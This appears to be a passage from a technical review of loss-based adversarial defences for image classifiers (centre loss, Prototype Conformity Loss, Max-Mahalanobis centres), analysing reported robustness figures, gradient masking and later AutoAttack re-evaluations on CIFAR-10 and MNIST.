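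There was already some evidence that attacked images land in unusual places. Eight months earlier, Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, had attacked MNIST networks with FGSM and tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones. For the network trained with centre loss, they used the distance from an image's features to the centre of the predicted class. For a cross-entropy network, they had to use the score of the predicted class. They set the threshold so that the share of attacked images missed equalled the share of clean images wrongly flagged. That share was 10.2% with centre loss and 37.7% with cross-entropy. So FGSM examples tend to stop well short of the wrong class's centre. But an attacker who knows about the detector can aim for that centre, and Wan and colleagues tried this only against a loss of their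 own, with a single-step attack.

The same experiment contains what seems to be the earliest attack on a classifier trained with centre loss, with mixed results. Centre loss raised clean accuracy from 99.32% to 99.53%. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, it lowered accuracy from 75.92% to 56.87%. At 0.2 it raised accuracy from 24.44% to 32.83%, and at 0.3 the two networks were about equal, at 15.13% and 14.51%. FGSM is too weak an attack to show which network was more robust, but the adversarial examples it found are still valid, and at 0.1 it fooled the network with centre loss on over 40% of the images.

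Later work on ordinary networks suggests another difficulty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) raised the attack budget in small steps and recorded the predicted class of each newly misclassified CIFAR-10 image. Most were assigned to the class that the network had ranked second for the clean image. Centre loss takes no account of that second class. It pulls a cat's features towards the cat centre equally hard whether the nearest other class is close or far away. Li and colleagues also doubt that the images of a real class vary little enough to gather around one point, and they proposed a loss on the gaps between class probabilities instead.

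### What Agarwal and colleagues measured

The researchers tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into 100 classes. They trained five models for each architecture and used t-tests to compare networks with and without centre loss. A t-test measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation between runs, so one lucky run cannot decide the result.

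The most striking gains were for ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Centre loss raised its accuracy from 0.81% to 29.26% under PGD and from 0% to 59.57% under the C&W attack. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that centre loss made classifiers substantially more robust to white-box and black-box attacks.

Centre loss did not help other networks. On DenseNet40, accuracy under C&W stayed at 0.18%. On a multilayer perceptron, the simplest network tested, accuracy under PGD on MNIST stayed at 0.08%, or about eight of the 10,000 test images. The low MNIST score is less surprising because MNIST tests usually allow much larger changes than CIFAR-10 tests, often up to 0.3. Even so, MNIST digits are easy to sort into compact groups, so one would expect some benefit if compactness were enough to protect a classifier.

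The t-tests show only that centre loss changed the measured accuracy. If centre loss works by making PGD stall, PGD will stall on all five models and the difference will be highly significant, even if the true robust accuracy is close to zero.

### Reading the numbers for gradient masking

Adding centre loss to ResNet18 reversed which attack was stronger. Without it, C&W left 0% of images correctly classified and PGD left 0.81%. With it, C&W left 59.57% and PGD left 29.26%. The two attacks may have used different norms, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The reversal is more informative because it suggests that centre loss hindered C&W's search far more than PGD's. If the perturbation budgets were the same, the 59.57% figure overestimates robustness, since PGD had already found adversarial examples for about half of those images.

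A C&W accuracy of 59.57% also needs explaining. The original attack does not limit the size of the change, so it nearly always succeeds if it runs for long enough. Images can survive it only if someone limits that size, in which case the survivors may be evidence of robustness, or if the search stops too early, in which case they are evidence of a weak attack. Readers cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these happened.

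Centre loss with the same weight on the same data took C&W accuracy to 59.57% on ResNet18 but left it at 0.18% on DenseNet40. One possible explanation is that DenseNet40's features remained spread out despite the penalty. Measuring the distances within and between classes on both networks would test this. If DenseNet40's classes were equally compact, compactness could not be what protected ResNet18.

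Compact features could cause masking. If the network sends every photograph of a cat to nearly the same point, the feature map must be almost flat across those photographs, like the toy tanh network at a high $k$. PGD starts on the flat part and may never reach the steep part between the cat and dog clusters, even if that part is well within the budget.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the single-pixel attack, which uses no gradients. It changes only one pixel, by any amount, and finds the pixel and its new colour by trying out candidates and looking at the network's output. They list it among the attacks that centre loss helps against, but on ResNet18 the networks with and without centre loss scored practically the same, 84.16% and 84.68%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that gradient masking does not affect black-box attacks, so a defence that only masks gradients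 should gain nothing here, which is roughly what happened.

Changing one pixel from black to white moves three colour values by 1 each, so the change has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$, almost the same as the 1.74 of a full perturbation under the usual PGD budget of 8/255. If centre loss had raised the ratio of the feature margin to the Lipschitz constant enough to protect an image against perturbations within that budget, it would also have protected the image against every single-pixel change.

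This still does not prove masking. The Lipschitz bound is only a sufficient condition, so a network can gain real robustness to small changes spread over the whole image without gaining any to a change concentrated in one place. The single-pixel attack is also weak. It left about 84% of images correctly classified on both networks, so centre loss could gain at most about 16 points, and fewer in practice because the network gets some images wrong before any attack. Settling the question would require a gradient-free attack with the same budget as PGD.

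### Combined with adversarial training

Agarwal and colleagues also added centre loss to adversarial training, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 61.39% to 65.78% for VGG19, an older 19-layer design, on CIFAR-10, but fell from 44.48% to 35.86% for DenseNet40 on CIFAR-100.

They tested these networks only against the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. BIM resembles PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point nearby, so it can fail if the gradient at the clean image is uninformative. The baseline of 61.39% also looks high. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at about 8/255, which suggests that the BIM test was milder. A mild attack can miss adversarial examples, so a gain of 4.39 points under one such attack is weak evidence for the combination. The loss of 8.62 points is harder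 to dismiss, because the adversarial examples that a weak attack does find are real. At the least, centre loss does not reliably improve an adversarially trained network.

### Later tests of plain centre loss

Evaluations of defences were often poor at the time of these experiments. Three months later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reported that other researchers had quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. However, the warning signs of gradient masking had been known since early 2018.

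The general idea was popular for a while. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) named two basic routes to robustness. One is to make features compact and well separated, and the other is to remove image features that an attacker can easily manipulate. A recent review had sorted the same defences into "gradient masking" and "robust optimisation", so Smith's scheme gave a more hopeful description of methods that might have been masking gradients.

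Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked plain centre loss again, as a baseline for a new method. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using the settings from the original face-recognition paper. They ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which push the image towards a chosen wrong class. They also used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network at random nearby points. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, with an adversarially trained network of the same design for comparison.

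| Attack | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + centre loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| PGD-50, untargeted | 3.6% | 4.3% | 47.8% |
| PGD-50, targeted | below 1% | below 1% | 69.8% |
| SPSA, untargeted | 1.2% | 6.0% | 67.8% |
| SPSA, targeted | 12.3% | 21.2% | 81.1% |

Under untargeted PGD, centre loss raises accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 70 images in 10,000. This small gain disappears under the targeted attack. An image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class is misclassified, so the robust accuracy of both networks is below 1%.

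It is odd that the targeted attack did better, because it has the harder job, and on the adversarially trained network it does worse, as one would expect. Very confident predictions probably explain this, since they stall an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the wrong class $t$ instead, and when $p_y$ is close to 1 its gradient is approximately

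$$\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_t ,$$

which does not vanish however confident the network is. If Agarwal and colleagues ran PGD in its usual untargeted form, their 29.26% could be inflated for the same reason, and a targeted run would be a cheap way to find out.

Centre loss looks better under SPSA, with gains of about five and nine points. But targeted PGD had already found adversarial examples within the budget for almost all of these images, so centre loss only made them harder for SPSA to find. SPSA also gets much stronger with more queries. When Pang and colleagues increased the number of random points per gradient estimate from 128 to 8,192 on another network in the same paper, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%.

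They ran C&W in its original form, with nine rounds of search and 1,000 steps per round, and reported how large a change the attack needed. The average ℓ2 length of the change was 0.07 for both networks, about a seventh of the usual budget of 0.5, and 0.63 for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.047 without centre loss and 0.048 with it.

Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to find the best settings for centre loss. They used Wen and colleagues' settings, so they did not repeat the experiment with λ = 1. A stronger pull might improve robustness more, although a network can also reduce the penalty by rescaling its features, which does not improve robustness. Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for plain centre loss at either weight. Such a test would add little for the original settings, since the network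 already misclassifies almost every image under targeted PGD. For the ResNet18 with λ = 1, it would show how much of the 29.26% reflects real robustness.

Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the moving centres. Because the centres move with the features, cross-entropy is needed to keep the classes apart. Training then has to balance the two loss terms, which leaves the classes less compact than they could be. Pang and colleagues instead fixed the centres before training, so they could drop cross-entropy and train the network only to bring each class's features close to its centre.

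## Prototype Conformity Loss: separating classes at several layers

Centre loss pulls each class together but leaves cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fix this with Prototype Conformity Loss, which also pushes classes apart, and applied it at several layers. They reported that, without adversarial training, a network trained this way kept 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 0.01% for the same network trained with cross-entropy alone. A year later, Croce and Hein measured only 0.28% accuracy under attack for a network trained with the new loss.

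### The three terms of the loss

For $K$ classes with prototypes $c_1,\dots,c_K$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}=\sum_i\Big\{\|\varphi(x_i)-c_{y_i}\|_2-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\Big(\|\varphi(x_i)-c_j\|_2+\|c_{y_i}-c_j\|_2\Big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the distance from an image's features to the prototype of its own class, so lowering it pulls the features towards that prototype. The second term, which is subtracted, is the average distance from the features to the other prototypes, so training pushes the features away from the wrong classes. The last term, also subtracted, is the average distance from the prototype of the image's class to the others, and it pushes the prototypes apart. Gradient descent adjusts the prototypes along with the network's weights, so unlike class centres, they need not sit at the mean of a class's features.

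Suppose the features of a cat photograph are at a distance of 1 from the cat prototype and an average of 9 from the others, and the cat prototype is an average of 9.5 from the others. The photograph contributes 1 − 9 − 9.5 = −17.5 to the loss. If the prototypes stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the features are exactly on the cat prototype, because moving them away adds the distance moved to the first term and lowers the loss through the second term by at most the same amount.

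But the prototypes also move, and the loss has no lower bound. The distance from an image's features to its class prototype is never greater than the distance through another prototype, so no image can contribute more than zero. Multiplying all features and prototypes by ten therefore makes the loss ten times as negative. The cat's contribution falls to −175, but the safe radius stays the same because it is the feature margin divided by $L$, and both grow tenfold.

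Enlarging the features and prototypes can lower prototype conformity loss even when an image is misclassified. Suppose the cat prototype is at 0 on a line, the dog prototype is at 10 and a cat image's features are at 8. The image contributes its distance to the cat prototype, minus its distance to the dog prototype, minus the distance between the prototypes, or 8 − 2 − 10 = −4. Multiplying all the positions by ten lowers this to −40, but the image stays on the dog's side. Enlarging the features can also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Centre loss, by contrast, falls when the features shrink.

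The loss also pushes features away from the other prototypes equally hard, whether those are near or far. Attacked images mostly end up in the class that the network had ranked second, so the distance to that class matters much more than the average distance to all nine other classes.

### Side branches and two stages of training

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used ResNet-110, a network of about 110 layers that they divide into a few numbered blocks. They applied the loss in three places, each with its own set of prototypes. After block 3, the loss acts on 512 numbers that a side branch computes by averaging each feature channel over the whole image and transforming the averages. After block 4, it acts directly on the averages of 256 channels. It also acts on the 1,024 features of a layer near the output, which they call layer 5.

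The rationale for applying Prototype Conformity Loss at several layers is that images of different classes look different, so their features should be far apart at every stage of the network. The extra losses also give the earlier layers a more direct training signal. However, the final layer's input does not pass through the branch after block 3. A wide margin between classes in that branch would protect a prediction made from the branch's own features, but not necessarily the network's final prediction.

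The network first trains with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), which helps clusters form sooner. It then trains for 300 epochs on the sum of the cross-entropy and the three prototype losses. A variant with adversarial training adds images attacked with FGSM or PGD to the second stage, at budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. The trained network classifies with an ordinary final layer, though Mustafa and colleagues say that the nearest-prototype rule performed equally well.

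### Proposition 2 and the radius it needs

Mustafa and colleagues support the loss with a geometric argument. For an image $x$, take the set of all feature vectors that an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$\{\varphi(x+\delta):\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

They call this the adversarial polytope. They state in Proposition 1 that reducing the overlap between the polytopes of different classes makes attacks less successful. Let $R$ be the greatest distance from the centre of a polytope to its outer boundary. By Proposition 2, if the two closest samples from different classes are more than $2R$ apart, the resulting decision boundary is robust against every perturbation within the budget.

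The core of this argument is sound if $R$ is measured from the clean features. Each polytope then fits inside a ball of radius $R$, and two such balls cannot touch if their centres are more than $2R$ apart. Some boundary therefore separates them, but the network may not use it. With the earlier prototypes at 0 and 10 and $R = 1$, a cat with features at 4.5 and a dog with features at 7 are 2.5 apart, which satisfies the condition. But the nearest-prototype rule puts the boundary at 5, so an attacker who moves the cat's features by slightly more than 0.5 changes the answer. The feature margin correctly reflects this risk, because it is calculated from distances to the prototypes and equals 0.5 here.

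The bigger problem is that the loss widens the distances between classes, but none of its terms depends on $R$, the farthest an attack can move the features. $R$ can be as large as $L$ times the length of the change to the image. At a budget of 0.03, a full perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.66. With $L=10$, $R$ could be as large as 16.6, and samples of different classes would have to be more than 33 apart to guarantee robustness.

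Mustafa and colleagues do not report a measurement of $R$, but their attack results show that the guarantee did not cover most test images. The network classified 90.45% of clean images correctly but only 27.2% under PGD, so for about 63 images in 100, the attack found a change within the budget that crossed the decision boundary.

### The reported robustness

The table gives the accuracy Mustafa and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.03 for every attack except C&W.

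| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Prototype Conformity Loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 32.6% | 37.3% | 27.2% |
| The same, with FGSM adversarial training | 91.28% | 75.8% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% |
| The same, with PGD adversarial training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the prototype loss raised accuracy under PGD from 0.17% to 25.9%, and to 36.1% when combined with PGD adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues concluded that their method beat all existing defences by a large margin. On CIFAR-10, this is true only when the loss is combined with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.02, accuracy under PGD was 39.3% with the prototype loss alone, 48.5% for the standard adversarially trained network published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, and 58.5% with the combination.

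Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but with the combined method it rose from 90.45% to 91.89%. This may be because the attacked training images were too easy. If so, the network learned less robustness from them than the PGD figure suggests.

To find out how much each depth contributed, Mustafa and colleagues trained networks with the loss at different layers, without adversarial training.

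| Layers with the loss | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 21.40% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 23.71% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81.92% | 30.96% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 88.75% | 33.74% | 10.47% |
| 4 | 90.51% | 39.90% | 11.90% |
| 5 | 91.11% | 47.02% | 13.56% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63% | 55.36% | 20.70% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45% | 67.71% | 27.23% |

Applying the loss at the first layer lowers clean accuracy by more than 16 points and gives no protection against PGD. Mustafa and colleagues explain that early layers cannot yet separate the classes. The loss works best near the output, and applying it at three layers doubles accuracy under PGD compared with layer 5 alone.

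The same short PGD attack produced every figure in the last column, so the steady rise is weaker evidence for applying the loss at several depths than it appears. The rise could mean that the networks have fewer adversarial examples, or only that those examples take longer to find. The large gap between FGSM and PGD also suggests that a longer search would have been worthwhile. If the gradient kept the same signs throughout the perturbation budget, one large step would work as well as many small ones. With the loss at three layers, the small steps reduced accuracy by 40 points more than the single step did, so the gradient must change considerably along the way.

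### The arguments against gradient masking

Mustafa and colleagues checked for three of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had published, found none, and concluded that their defence did not mask gradients. Iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. White-box attacks were more effective than black-box ones, with PGD accuracy at 27.2% when the attacker used the network's own gradients and 76.4% when the adversarial images came from a separate VGG-19 network. Accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew, and reached zero for very large changes.

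These checks compare attacks with one another, so they are only as informative as the attacks themselves. The only black-box test used adversarial images made on other networks, which is a weak attack if the surrogate network is a poor match. In a separate transfer test, apparently on the version with PGD adversarial training, accuracy fell from 88.80% to 71.72% when the surrogate was Madry and colleagues' network instead of the ordinary VGG-19. Mustafa and colleagues did not try an attack that searches without gradients.

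The white-box PGD was also weak. It ran for ten steps, each a tenth of the 0.03 budget, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.03 in total. But PGD starts at a random point, and on average half of the values start on the wrong side of their original value. If the most damaging change to a pixel is +0.03 and the search starts at −0.015, ten steps bring it only to +0.015. FGSM changes every value by the full 0.03 in a single step.

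Mustafa and colleagues also ran what they called an adaptive white-box attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the learned prototypes and maximised the sum of the cross-entropy and the prototype loss, rather than the cross-entropy alone. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.2% to 27.09%, or about 11 test images in 10,000. For the version with PGD adversarial training, it fell from 46.7% to 44.75%. They took these small drops as evidence that the defence held up against an attacker who knew about it.

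### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested the defence in 2020 at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314. The network's clean accuracy was 89.16%, and they list its claimed robust accuracy as 32.32%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. The budget is about 5% larger than 0.03, far too small a difference to explain the drop.

The four attacks in AutoAttack did very differently on their own:

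| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio, targeted | 1.13% |
| FAB, targeted | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| All four combined | 0.28% |

Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy uses the same loss as ordinary PGD and no information about the prototypes, yet it reduced accuracy to a quarter of the claimed figure. Targeted attacks were stronger still. Aiming at nine wrong classes in turn reduced accuracy under the logit-ratio attack to 1.13%, from 4.54% for the untargeted version with five random starts. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower than under FAB alone because the attacks failed on different images. Of the 71 images on which FAB failed, 43 were misclassified under at least one of the other attacks.

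Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks. The network therefore passes Mustafa and colleagues' check that white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, even though its robust accuracy is almost zero. The result also shows that the network's gradients were far from useless. But the 33.91% accuracy under Square Attack is very close to the 32.32% claimed under a white-box attack. A good gradient-free attack would have nearly matched the original PGD, which should have raised doubts about how well PGD was using the gradients.

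Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD on the same network, with 100 steps and five random starts, using three losses and three step sizes. The table gives the accuracy left in each case.

| Loss that the attack raises | Step of ε/10 | Step of ε/4 | Step of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| C&W | 18.27% | 14.75% | 4.42% |
| Logit ratio | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% |

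Longer runs and more starts reduced accuracy to 17.04%, about half the claimed figure, even with the original step size and loss. Larger steps reduced it to 4.39%. The choice of loss made much less difference, at most about five percentage points for any one step size.

The largest step, 2ε, is an odd choice for a gradient attack. It moves a pixel value from anywhere in the budget to one of its two edges, so the search jumps from corner to corner instead of increasing the loss gradually. Croce and Hein found that it did worse than smaller steps on most of the other networks. They liken it to an "informed random search" and suspect that it works best where a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient-following. On this network, the gradients probably point in useful directions on a large scale but are misleading for small steps. That is a mild form of gradient masking,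 and none of the three checks detected it.

### Why attacking the training loss was not enough

Mustafa and colleagues' adaptive attack used the class prototypes in its loss but still searched for ten steps. Accuracy fell sharply when Croce and Hein improved the search while keeping the cross-entropy loss. The earlier attack had been failing because of its step size and number of steps, which changing the loss does not fix.

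Maximising the prototype loss was not a promising way to attack the network. The prototypes stay fixed during an attack, so the term for the distances between them has no effect on the gradient. The attacker raises the remaining terms by moving the features away from their own prototype and towards all nine others at once. But a successful attack needs to reach only one wrong class, and the shortest path to it may lead away from the other eight. The network also makes its prediction with an ordinary final layer, so features can move far from their prototype without changing the predicted class.

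A loss that works well for training may not work well for an attack, so adding it to the attack does not make a test adequate. A useful adaptive test of this defence would have used more steps, several step sizes and one target class at a time, none of which requires knowledge of the prototypes.

### Which network did Croce and Hein test?

The claimed accuracy of 32.32% is not among the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, which give 27.2% without adversarial training and 42.5% or 46.7% with it. In their appendix, Croce and Hein identify the network as a publicly available ResNet-110 and list it once, whereas they list versions of Pang and colleagues' defences with and without adversarial training separately.

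The results in Mustafa and colleagues' code repository match Croce and Hein's figures more closely. The repository's results table has one row for their method, with 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD. Croce and Hein's tables give 89.16% and 32.32%, and separate training runs of the same method could easily differ by that much. The repository's table gives no results for adversarial training, which has its own scripts, so the network that Croce and Hein tested was most likely trained without adversarial examples.

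They list no AutoAttack result for the adversarially trained version, and their result for the plain version does not show what it would be. The adversarially trained version may well have some real robustness, since adversarial training provides it even without prototypes. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points in the same tests, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The 46.7% for the combined method is best treated as unverified, because it comes from the same ten-step PGD attack that overestimated the robustness of the plain version.

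The MNIST results give some reason to doubt it. At a budget of 0.3, Mustafa and colleagues reported that their method combined with PGD adversarial training kept 39.8% accuracy under their PGD attack. Croce and Hein measured 88.50% for Madry and colleagues' MNIST network at the same budget, under the much stronger AutoAttack. So even a weak attack fooled the combined method on about three digits out of five, on a dataset where adversarial training by itself works very well. The training budgets, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, may have contributed, because at 0.5 an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey.

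### The longer version

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues expanded the paper in 2020 as *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, adding a comparison that replaced their loss with centre loss, contrastive loss or triplet loss at the same three depths. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 6.93% with centre loss, 24.5% with contrastive loss, 25.51% with triplet loss and 27.2% with Prototype Conformity Loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 6.1% and 9.1% with the first three losses and 25.9% with Prototype Conformity Loss.

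Centre loss is the only one of the four losses that never explicitly pushes classes apart, so the comparison seems to show that separation matters more than compactness. The higher scores cannot come only from features growing without limit, since contrastive and triplet loss stop pushing once they reach a set margin. But all the figures again come from ten-step PGD, so it is unclear whether separation made the networks more robust or only harder to attack in small steps. The contrastive and triplet networks also had no final classification layer, and the paper does not explain how the attacks obtained class scores from them.

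The new version prints the loss with squared distances, which changes it more than one might expect. The gradient with respect to an image's features becomes

$$2\Big(\varphi(x_i)-c_{y_i}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\big(\varphi(x_i)-c_j\big)\Big)=2\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}c_j-c_{y_i}\Big).$$

The features $\varphi(x_i)$ cancel out, so every photograph of a cat gets the same push away from the average of the other prototypes, wherever its features are, and nothing pulls it back towards the cat prototype. With the cat prototype at 0 and the dog prototype at 10, a cat on its prototype contributes 0 − 100 − 100 = −200 to the loss. A cat at −10 contributes 100 − 400 − 100 = −400, which is lower even though the cat is further from its prototype. As printed, this loss separates classes without making them compact. Any compactness would have to come from the cross-entropy, or from code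 that weights the terms differently from the formula.

The description of PGD changed as well, from steps of ε/10 to steps of ε/4. Yet the accuracies in the main CIFAR-10 results are the same in both versions, including the 27.2% and 46.7% under PGD. On the network that Croce and Hein tested, this change of step size lowered accuracy by more than three points, although they used more steps. A different loss formula and a different attack are very unlikely to have produced identical results, so at least one of the papers probably misdescribes what Mustafa and colleagues ran.

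The MNIST comparison gained a column for Madry and colleagues' network, which the 2019 paper left out. At a budget of 0.15, that network keeps 93.7% accuracy under PGD, while Prototype Conformity Loss keeps 62.5% alone and 80.2% with PGD adversarial training. The text still gives a relative gain of 41.4% over the second-best method on MNIST, but that figure compares 62.5% with the 44.2% of a weaker defence.

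According to the caption to a series of feature plots, the prototypes move apart during training, which results in "guaranteed robustness". The plots show clean CIFAR-10 features reduced to two dimensions and contain no information about $R$, which the guarantee requires.

Mustafa and colleagues do not cite AutoAttack in the longer version, and they seem never to have published a reply to Croce and Hein's result. In November 2025, the front page of their repository still listed 31.10% accuracy under PGD and did not mention AutoAttack.

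## Max-Mahalanobis centres: fixing the prototypes in advance

Prototype Conformity Loss pushes prototypes apart during training, but a network can lower it just by making all its features larger. Pang and colleagues prevented this by fixing the class centres before training. They placed the centres as far apart as possible on a sphere of fixed size, and the network only has to learn to map each image to the centre for its class. On CIFAR-10, they reported 31.4% accuracy under attack for a network trained only on clean images, and 55.0% for one that also had adversarial training. In two independent evaluations in 2020, the accuracy of networks without adversarial training fell to almost zero. The adversarially trained network kept 43.48%.

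### Where the centres go

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is the same squared distance that centre loss uses, but with no cross-entropy beside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}}=\frac12\,\|\varphi(x)-c_y\|_2^2 .$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the spread of a class. This method assumes the same spread for every class in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance reduces to ordinary straight-line distance.

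All $K$ centres have the same length $s$, which Pang and colleagues set to 10. They choose the directions that make the largest inner product between any two centres as small as possible, which is the same as making the smallest angle as wide as possible. There is a limit to how far this can go. The squared length of the sum of all the centres cannot be negative, so

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_j c_j\Big\|_2^2=Ks^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle c_i,c_j\rangle .$$

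The last sum has $K(K-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-s^2/(K-1)$, and the largest cannot be below the average. The best arrangement gives every pair exactly this value, and it exists whenever the feature space has at least $K-1$ dimensions. Every two centres are then the same distance apart:

$$D=s\sqrt{\frac{2K}{K-1}} .$$

With three classes in two dimensions, the centres form an equilateral triangle. Suppose the centres have length 1 and the first is at (1, 0). The inner product of any two centres has to be −1/2, so the other two both have a first coordinate of −1/2. Since their length is 1, their second coordinates are $\pm\sqrt3/2\approx\pm0.866$. The signs must be opposite for the inner product of these two centres to be $1/4-3/4=-1/2$. Multiplying by 10 gives (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66), each 17.3 from the other two.

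With ten classes and $s=10$, the centres are 14.9 apart, so an image whose features land exactly on its class centre has a feature margin of about 7.5. Because the centres are fixed, the network can't lower the loss by rescaling its features. A low loss therefore means compact classes at a known separation, which is not true of centre loss or Prototype Conformity Loss.

The loss still does not limit the Lipschitz constant $L$, though, and $L$ would have to be below about 4.3 to protect such an image against every change within a budget of 8/255. Equal spacing may even reduce robustness for classes that look alike. Photographs of cats resemble photographs of dogs more than photographs of trucks, but the three centres are equally far apart, so the feature map has to stretch the differences between cats and dogs more than those between cats and trucks. Pang and colleagues suspected that equal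 spacing would not suit datasets with related classes, and sketched but did not test a version that puts such classes closer together.

### The argument from sample density

Their argument for robustness starts from a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training data than learning an ordinary one. Because new data is expensive, Pang and colleagues proposed instead to pack the features of the existing images more densely, so that each image would have enough close neighbours of its own class for robust learning.

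They define sample density as the number of training images in a small region of feature space divided by the region's volume. All features with the same loss $\ell$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2\ell}$ around the class centre, so the natural region is a thin shell between two such spheres. For a class with $N_k$ training images and an $n$-dimensional feature space, they derive

$$\text{density}\ \propto\ \frac{N_k\,p_k(\ell)}{\ell^{(n-1)/2}},$$

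where $p_k(\ell)$ describes how the loss varies among the images of the class. As the loss falls, the shell shrinks and the density rises steeply. (The exponent should strictly be $(n-2)/2$, since the thickness of the shell also depends on its radius, but with many dimensions this hardly matters.)

Cross-entropy, by contrast, depends only on differences between class scores. A network can keep lowering it by moving features further out, so the features of the images with the lowest loss tend to be spread thinly.

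The formula shows that the loss makes features dense, but the argument that density leads to robustness is much weaker. Schmidt and colleagues' result is about how many different images the network learns from, and moving the features of 5,000 cat photographs closer together does not add any images. Density also depends on scale, like the other measures of compactness, so halving every feature and every centre raises it by a factor of $2^n$ without changing any predictions. Finally, density describes where the network maps clean training images, while an attacker looks for images that it maps elsewhere.

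### Fixed centres and learned ones

Fixed centres cannot collapse to one point as learned ones can, so Pang and colleagues could train on the squared distance alone.

Pang had already used the same centres in 2018, with Chao Du and Jun Zhu, in a classifier called Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis. It turns the distances to the centres into class scores and trains on the cross-entropy of those scores. Since all the centres have the same length, the loss simplifies to

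$$-\log\frac{\exp\langle\varphi(x),c_y\rangle}{\sum_j\exp\langle\varphi(x),c_j\rangle}.$$

The 2018 loss barely pulls features towards their centre. In the three-class example, suppose an image of the first class has features at (1, 0). Its inner products with the three centres are 10, −5 and −5, so the 2018 loss is about 0.0000006 and training has almost nothing left to reduce. But the features are still a distance of 9 from their centre at (10, 0). The 2019 loss at the same point is 40.5, and it reaches zero only at the centre.

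### What Pang and colleagues reported

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in it learned from untargeted attacks.

| Training | Network | Clean | PGD-50, untargeted | PGD-50, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 classifier | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 9.7% | below 1% |
| Fixed centres, random directions | ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | ResNet-32 | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
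| Max-Mahalanobis centres | ResNet-110 | 93.6% | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | ResNet-32 | 80.9% | 53.9% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training, Max-Mahalanobis centres | ResNet-32 | 81.8% | 55.0% | 70.1% |

Random centres did nearly as well as optimal ones, which makes sense because they are almost as far apart on average. The root-mean-square distance between random centres of length 10 is 14.1, against 14.9 for the best arrangement, although some random pairs will be closer. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the squared-distance loss rather than the placement of the centres.

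Attacks on the cross-entropy might not suit a network trained on distances, so Pang and colleagues adapted them. Their untargeted PGD moved an image's features as far as possible from the correct centre, and their targeted PGD moved the features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. They also ran the gradient-free SPSA attack on the same distances. Its success rate rose towards PGD's with more queries, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

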